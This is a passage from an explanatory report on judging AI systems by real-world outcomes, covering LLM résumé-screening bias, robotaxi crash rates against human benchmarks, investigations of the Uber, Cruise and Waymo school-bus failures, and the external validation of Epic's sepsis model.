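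A small sample can also produce a low ratio by chance. With 100 men and 100 women, pass rates of 30% and 21% would give the same ratio of 0.70, but a gap at least this large would occur about 14% of the time even if the screen treated both groups alike. With the same pass rates among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, such a gap would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

A ratio above 0.80 doesn't prove that a screen is fair. Pass rates of 72% and 60% give a ratio of 0.83, but the 12-point gap is as large as any in Karvonen and Marks's main results. A screen can discriminate even with a ratio of 1 if the group it treats unfairly is better qualified. Tests with altered résumés avoid this problem by keeping qualifications the same, but they work best alongside pass-rate ratios because a test that changes only names can't detect a penalty for career breaks.

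The guideline's legal future is uncertain because it belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies have used for almost 50 years and may soon be withdrawn. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law in workplaces, has sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The National Law Review notes that withdrawal wouldn't change how other agencies apply the guidelines, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still be liable for unequal outcomes.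 The calculation would still be useful without the 0.80 threshold.

### What altered résumés leave out

Most of these experiments test general models with short prompts. Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, and even Karvonen and Marks usually left out a detailed job description. A commercial product may use a different model, add fixed requirements such as a licence, or combine several scores. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared general models with one built for hiring and found significant demographic biases in the general ones. But the study seems to come from Eightfold, which sells hiring software, so its findings need independent confirmation. Many employers also have a person review the model's choices, though the University of Washington (2025) reports that people often follow a biased recommendation.

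Few of the experiments measure whether a model picks better employees, because two applicants who differ only in name would do the job equally well. Wilson and Caliskan checked that their models gave higher scores to résumés from the advertised occupation, but this shows only that the models could distinguish accountants from teachers. To find out whether a model chooses the better of two accountants, an employer would have to hire some of the people it rejected and compare their work with that of the people it chose.

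## Crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers

Unlike a mistaken rejection in hiring, a serious crash usually leaves a record, whether a person or a computer was driving. Researchers can therefore compare the number of crashes per mile for human drivers and driverless cars. Most of the American evidence concerns Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs robotaxis in more than ten cities.

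### Making the comparison fair

The main difficulty is counting the same kinds of crashes for driverless cars and human drivers. Companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to NHTSA, and until June 2025 this included any physical contact. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by 1 mile per hour or more. Records of human drivers' crashes come mainly from the police, who never hear about many of them. Comparing the two sets of records directly would make driverless cars look much more dangerous than they are.

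Researchers can avoid most of this problem by counting only crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. Waymo also corrects for unreported human crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Dividing the number of reported injury crashes by 0.68 gives an estimate of the total.

Another common mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the right comparison is with the crashed-vehicle rate of 3.3. Compared with the crash rate of 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look almost 80% more dangerous.

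People crash more often in dense city centres than in suburbs. Waymo takes human crash rates from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose people have 5 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown, the human benchmark is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 injury crashes per million miles.

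### Waymo's record to June 2026

In September 2026, Waymo published results for about 271 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The results include crashes that were other drivers' fault.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
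| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

At these rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Injury crashes were 93% less common for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The serious-injury rate is based on only about three crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58, so chance can't explain the difference.

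The correction for unreported crashes doesn't explain the difference either. Waymo applied the correction only to the "any injury" benchmark, which would fall to about 2.6 without it. Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than that.

### A check by outside researchers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. The researchers took federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that happened off public roads, under human control or without a real crash. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

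Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but errors of judgement are unlikely to explain this gap. About 203 of the 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars in the sample would have had to be worth reporting to match the human rate, more than three times as many as the researchers found. The study also relies on Waymo for the mileage, but the company would have to be reporting three times its true mileage to hide a crash rate as high as that of human drivers.

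The results differed between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so little data, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own figures, its injury crash rate there was 84% below the human rate.

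In San Francisco, the comparison depends heavily on the benchmark for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71, about five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gives most weight to the busy streets where its cars drive, while the area used by Teoh and colleagues also includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Teoh and colleagues also noticed that the official mileage for human drivers in San Francisco and Phoenix changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error.

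Waymo's claim that at least 841 people avoided injury is therefore less certain than it sounds. Its cars' injury crash rate is still 55% below the overall IIHS rate of 1.49 per million miles, but by that benchmark they avoided only about 220 injury crashes. Correcting the IIHS rate for unreported crashes raises the number avoided to about 410. These lower figures probably understate the benefit, because they compare Waymo's mostly urban driving with human driving across whole metropolitan areas. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less is strong under any of these benchmarks, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on which one is right.

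### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a measure of crashes that doesn't depend on police reports, and people have a financial reason to file claims. Liability claims also partly reflect fault, because they are for damage that a driver allegedly caused to others.

The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, which were 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. These percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

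Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, so some of this advantage could come from features such as automatic emergency braking. The study also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%. Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate, and Waymo helped produce the study. Still, the result agrees with the crash data despite using a quite different method.

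### How driverless crashes differ in kind

Researchers can compare the mix of crash types without the mileage data needed to calculate crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crashes from 2021 to 2024 for all US operators of driverless cars that report to NHTSA with a national sample of police-reported crashes for human drivers.

Two types of crash consistently made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large as among human crashes, and the share involving a single vehicle was 19% to 56% as large. For example, if single-vehicle crashes made up 10% of human crashes, they would make up about 2% to 6% of driverless ones. The ranges are wide because Jang tried several definitions of a crash serious enough to count.

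Driverless cars also rear-ended another car only about once for every eight times they were rear-ended. Human drivers rear-end other cars about as often as they are rear-ended.

A smaller share of one crash type doesn't prove a lower rate, because other types could have become more common. But Waymo's own figures also suggest lower rates. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected. The difference was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

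One possible reason is that driverless cars brake abruptly and surprise the drivers behind them. If this caused many crashes, Waymo's cars would probably be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that they were hit from behind 40% less often per mile, although with only 13 such crashes the data are also consistent with no difference. The cars may still brake more sharply than necessary, but there is no sign that this outweighs their advantages.

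Jang used a language model to classify the written crash descriptions, but its labels matched the coded federal data on crash type only 74% of the time. The labels also tended to reflect the operators' point of view. In 26 cases, the damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang therefore used the coded data for the rear-end result. The finding about turns relies on the model, so it is less reliable.

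Many robotaxis are also empty when they crash, which makes an injury less likely. Jang found that 28% of the driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones. The driverless rate rose to 44% when someone was in the car, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Empty cars probably account for some of Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes too, but they can't account for most of it, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments were also 82% less common.

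### Roads and behaviour the figures leave out

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Matching the human benchmark to the same areas makes the comparison fair for those roads, but it gives no evidence about other places. The cities in Waymo's data get little snow, and the September figures exclude freeways and newer cities, such as Houston and Dallas.

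The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day either, although people crash more often late at night. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this is because Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, the comparison makes them look somewhat less safe than they are, but nobody has published the mileage needed to check.

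Insurers have to estimate the risk in a new city before the cars have driven there. In the pricing paper, Jang points out that over 90% of Waymo's miles in the study came from three metropolitan areas and that each software update may change the risk. A system trained mostly in Phoenix could do worse on San Francisco's denser streets. Jang's method gives more weight to experience from similar cities, but testing whether this improves the forecasts would require data from about 12 cities.

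Streetsblog USA (2026) raises another objection, arguing that average human driving is too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with existing traffic shows their effect on road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. This is a good reason to use the average when deciding whether robotaxis reduce crashes. But a car that crashes less often than the average driver could still cause crashes that a careful driver would easily avoid. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a fleet safe.

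Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that harms nobody. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child doesn't raise the crash rate, although such behaviour led Waymo to recall its software. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) describes a federal inquiry into Tesla cars that broke traffic laws soon after their launch. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data on human drivers don't count such vehicles. For example, it omits a crash in which a stopped robotaxi makes someone swerve into a third car.

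Finally, even with a lower crash rate per mile, robotaxis might not reduce the number of crashes if they greatly increased traffic. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to increase by more than 80% for this to happen. That threshold seems too low, because at Waymo's published rates, about 5.6 robotaxi miles would have to replace each mile of human driving before injury crashes increased. But this calculation applies only when robotaxis replace human-driven cars. When they replace train journeys or walks, or drive around empty, they add car crashes.

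### Operators without published mileage

US operators have to report their crashes but not their mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, and 10 involving Zoox. Without mileage, these counts can't show whether either fleet was safer than Waymo's or than human drivers.

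In July 2026, Tesla reported 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). At the IIHS rate, human drivers would average about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance and have a 21% chance of having none. Tesla's claim would therefore be weak evidence of a lower crash rate even if "notable" meant "police-reportable", which is unclear.

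*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the total had passed one million miles by September 3. Human drivers would have about four reportable crashes over that distance and less than a 2% chance of having none, so a record without crashes would now be evidence that the robotaxis crash less often than people. But in November, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reported that robotaxi crashes in the federal data had risen faster than mileage. A few crashes can change such a trend, and comparing them with human crashes would require filtering them first, as Teoh and colleagues did. For now, neither Tesla's announcements nor its critics' counts establish whether its robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

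吴 (2026) similarly observes in a Chinese news report, *事故最少、车却越来越少，特斯拉Robotaxi到底怎么了？*, that Tesla's crash record looks good but its fleet and mileage are far smaller than Waymo's. The American results also can't establish the safety of driverless fleets in China, such as Baidu's Apollo Go. Those cars use different software in different traffic, so their crash rates need to be compared with those of human drivers in the same cities.

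### Too few miles to compare deaths

At about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause roughly three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a record with no deaths would be just enough to show that Waymo's cars are no more deadly than human drivers. One death would make the evidence much weaker, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 16% chance of one death or none. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison of deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles.

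In the IIHS data for the areas studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the death rate partly because a crash that kills one person can involve several vehicles. At 2.2 per 100 million miles, about six of Waymo's cars would have been in fatal crashes. Waymo's "serious injury or death" category contains only about three crashes, so probably three or fewer were fatal. A fleet as dangerous as the human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having three or fewer cars in fatal crashes.

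Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the company's simulator. They also cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't show fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

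If Waymo's cars cause far fewer deaths than human drivers, another 250 million miles of driving may be enough to show it. By then, human drivers in Waymo's place would be expected to have caused about six deaths, and an equally dangerous fleet would have only about a 5% chance of having caused two or fewer. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo would drive that far in about 16 months, probably with many software updates along the way.

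## Investigations of individual driving failures

Crash rates can show that a fleet is safer than human drivers, but finding out why a particular car hit someone requires an investigation. Investigators can often identify the cause because a driverless car records what its sensors detected, how its software classified each object, where it predicted the object would go and what braking it commanded. They can check each step in turn to find what went wrong. The cause may be an error in a learned component, a rule that engineers wrote, or a lapse by the people supervising the car, and each calls for a different remedy.

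Investigating a single crash doesn't show how often the same weakness causes harm. To calculate that, investigators would need to know how many times cars encountered the same situation, and companies seldom publish that number.

### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The road was dry and had street lights, but there was no crosswalk where the woman crossed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

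| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Predicted no path, but considered her out of the way |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
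| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switched between these two predictions |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |

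The sensors detected the woman from about 350 feet away, which left plenty of time to stop, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's classification and earlier positions. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A single position gives no direction of travel, so a woman walking steadily across the road looked like a series of stationary objects. When a classification lasted long enough to give her a direction, the software assumed that she was following the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

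Recognising her as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software didn't expect pedestrians to cross the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movements, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

The braking rules removed the last chance to reduce the harm. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second to check that the danger was real or let the operator take over. It didn't alert the operator when this second began. If, after that second, the hardest permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software only slowed the car gently, because it wasn't designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

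When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the woman at about 17 miles per hour instead of 39. Brakes take time to build force, so the impact speed would have been higher, but she would also have had slightly longer to get out of the way.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's software switched it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With the braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

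The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the cabin videos. The NTSB also mentioned the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

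Of these failures, only the unstable classification looks like an error of a learned component. Engineers chose to discard the earlier positions, to leave out people crossing outside crosswalks and to hold back the brakes. Kästner's advice to treat a learned model as an unreliable component applies well here, because the software could have tracked a moving object without knowing what it was.

The crash gives almost no information about how often the software would have made such a mistake. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Without a count of those encounters, nobody can tell whether the software failed in one of every ten or one of every thousand.

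### The Cruise car that pulled over after a crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise explained the mistake when it recalled 950 cars the following month. The software had registered the collision but wrongly identified it as a side impact, so it moved the car out of traffic when the car should have stayed where it was. Engineers from Exponent, a consulting firm Cruise hired to review the crash, found that one of the car's side cameras had shown the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software failed to use this evidence that she was there.

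The taxi's perception system got the location of the impact wrong, and the taxi then pulled over as it was designed to. Moving out of traffic makes sense after a scrape with another car, but it is extremely dangerous if someone may be under the wheels. Suppose that blocking a lane causes a loss of 1 and dragging a person a loss of 100,000. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 100,000. One uncertain estimate of where the impact occurred can hardly justify that much confidence. Nobody was inside the taxi to overrule the software, and the recall changed it to keep the car still after a similar crash.

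Cruise initially failed to tell regulators clearly that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and later paid penalties for this. The company's conduct doesn't show how common the technical failure was. Another driver rarely knocks a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car, so ordinary test miles would include very few chances to observe the failure.

### Poor visibility and a power cut

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which drivers were using the company's Full Self-Driving software in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. The agency mainly wanted to determine whether the software could detect when visibility had become inadequate and respond safely.

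Several errors could lead to such a crash. Glare may hide a person from the cameras completely, in which case better training on the same images won't help. A learned component may miss a person who is still faintly visible, or the software may fail to warn the driver that visibility is too poor. The driver, who must supervise a Level 2 system, may also have failed to watch the road. Four crashes justify an investigation, but estimating how dangerous the software is in fog also requires knowing how many miles Teslas drove in fog.

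A large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put traffic lights out of action, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo said its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm this. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late.

This was mainly a failure of planning. Abstention works well when one car in a fleet is uncertain, because a person can quickly help it. But a power cut or a flood makes many cars uncertain at once, so a company can't work out how many helpers it needs from a normal day's requests.

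### Waymo's cars and school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to remain stopped. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta with no safety operator inside approached the right side of a bus from a side street while children were getting off. The car stopped, then turned across the front of the bus and drove past its left side, where a stop arm was extended.

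NHTSA learned from the media that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus, and opened an investigation on October 17. The agency judged that there had probably been earlier incidents, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After this change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to make room.

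The feature hadn't caused this behaviour before the release, and the new prediction method caused it only in combination with the feature. Testing either alone could easily have missed the problem. The recall report doesn't specify whether the prediction method was learned, although companies commonly use learned systems for this task. Prioritising making room over waiting for the bus was a design error.

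Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix in all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. On December 10, the company reported a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

Many of the known incidents took place in Austin, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The district had documented 19 violations by late November, according to an email to Waymo from NHTSA's head of defect investigations (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) reports that five of the violations came after Waymo told the district on November 5 that its updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five violations may not have had the correction yet, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until November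 17.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. In early December, the district provided seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed, and the district's total reached 24 by mid-January.

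At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, a human error made after the software had rightly stopped the car and requested help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12 and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the same bus illegally.

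### Whether the correction worked

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction on November 17, 2025. The agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.

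Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes this reply and notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. The query does not establish that the correction failed, and none of these accounts mentions a collision in the school bus incidents. A separate investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), concerns a Waymo car that injured a child near a school in January.

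The correction didn't end the violations, since more incidents followed it, but it may have made them less frequent. The defect was widespread for only about two months before the correction, whereas the period since then includes about nine months of school. If NHTSA had counted, for example, 14 incidents in the first period and 18 in the second, most would have come after the correction even though the number per month had fallen from seven to two.

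Austin's counts are too small to settle the question. The district counted 19 violations between mid-August and late November, or about 1.5 per school week, and five more by mid-January, or about one per school week. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The lack of citations since March is better evidence of improvement. Austin had about 20 weeks of school between late March and early November. If violations had continued at one per week and the district had kept issuing citations in the same way, the chance of going this long without a citation would be about one in 500 million. This suggests that something Waymo changed after the recall reduced violations in Austin, but it is weaker evidence about other cities. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the known cases are probably a small part of the total, because many places have no cameras on their school buses.

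Waymo hasn't published how often its cars encounter stopped school buses, so it isn't clear whether they passed them illegally less often than human drivers did. Austin's cameras record just over 7,000 illegal passes in a year, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's cars made 24 over a similar period, about 0.7% of the total. They therefore broke the law less often than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered one.

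### Repairing a learned behaviour

Engineers can often fix a coding error completely, as Autoware's developers did after the software froze in a roundabout. Part of Waymo's problem was this kind of error. The recall changed the software so that making room for other vehicles no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus, and engineers can check directly that the new rule is in place.

But the rule helps only when the software recognises a school bus with active signals. As with pedestrians, nobody can define exactly what one looks like, so Waymo also needed more examples. A spokesperson says in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that the company had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. Training on such data can make recognition errors rarer, but it doesn't prove that none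 remain. If a fleet met 10,000 stopped buses a week and recognised 99.9% of them, it would still miss ten.

Checking this kind of repair takes many encounters. By the 3/n rule, showing that a car passes illegally at most once in 1,000 encounters would require about 3,000 encounters without a violation. If the four-hour test in Austin had included 200 encounters, finding no violations would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 1.5%. A test in a parking lot also leaves out much of what happens on a busy street, such as a remote assistant giving a wrong answer.

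Replaying the original failure is a useful but much weaker check. Uber ran the sensor data from Tempe through a September 2018 version of its software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. The developers already knew about this crash when they made the changes, so the result shows that the new version could handle this pedestrian on this road but is weak evidence about other situations, just as a correct answer on a training image is weak evidence about new images.

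Uber's other changes are more reassuring because they make a wrong classification less dangerous, whatever causes it. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, and braked hard even if it could only reduce the force of a crash. Volvo's emergency braking also stayed on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, so this may not hold at the 45 miles per hour allowed in Tempe.

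A repair can also stop working when other parts of the software change. Waymo's feature for making room had caused no known trouble with school buses until a new prediction method changed the information the feature received. Companies can reduce this risk by testing every new release on recordings of all past failures. These tests would catch a known mistake if it returned, but the August 20 release caused one that Waymo had no record of, and its engineers noticed the pattern only after about a month of driving on public roads.

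## Clinical prediction tools measured in hospitals

Hospital records cover every patient, including those a prediction tool never flagged, and they usually show who turned out to be ill. Researchers can therefore count the cases a tool missed as well as those it caught. The known reports of Waymo's cars passing school buses, by contrast, do not cover every case.

### From the developer's test to a randomised trial

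Evidence about a clinical tool comes in four main forms:

- In a developer's own test, the company checks the tool on cases it kept out of training. They usually come from the same hospitals, and the company chooses how to define the illness.
- In an external validation, researchers run the tool on patients from another place or time. They learn how well it picks out the sick ones, but not whether anyone benefits.
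- In a before-and-after comparison, a hospital looks at deaths or treatment before and after it switched the tool on. New staff, a mild winter or a training campaign in the same months could produce the same difference.
- In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients or wards get the tool, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average.

Few studies of clinical prediction tools measure their effects on real care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis warnings in emergency care. Only three measured such effects, and only one of those was a randomised trial.

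### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a major American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Every 15 minutes, it adds up weighted facts from the patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100. Epic had built and tested the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time outside researchers published what they described as its first independent validation.

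That study was Wong, Otles and colleagues' *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which was Michigan's own setting and within the range Epic suggested. Their figures imply the following counts:

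| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 stays | 6,128 stays |
| No alert | 1,709 stays | 29,775 stays |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Its specificity was 83%, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. False alarms are normal when a condition is uncommon, but the rarity of sepsis doesn't explain why the model missed so many cases.

Developers often summarise such results as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC at Michigan Medicine was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and earlier studies with its customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

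In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset, not to a wrong calculation. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

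Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would have missed even more than 67% of the sepsis cases. It also wouldn't have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Epic's other argument was better. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 hadn't received antibiotics promptly, and Jercich quotes the company as saying that the model would probably have found these patients when others might have missed them. The researchers cited the same 183 as a sign of failure because they were only 7% of all sepsis cases. The model flagged about 38 stays for each of the 183. If a nurse spends five minutes checking each stay, finding one of these patients takes a little over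 three hours, which might be worth it for a condition this deadly. But nurses would have to keep checking carefully after dozens of alerts that find no such patient.

Michigan may also have been a difficult place for the model. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

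### Predicting a stand-in for illness

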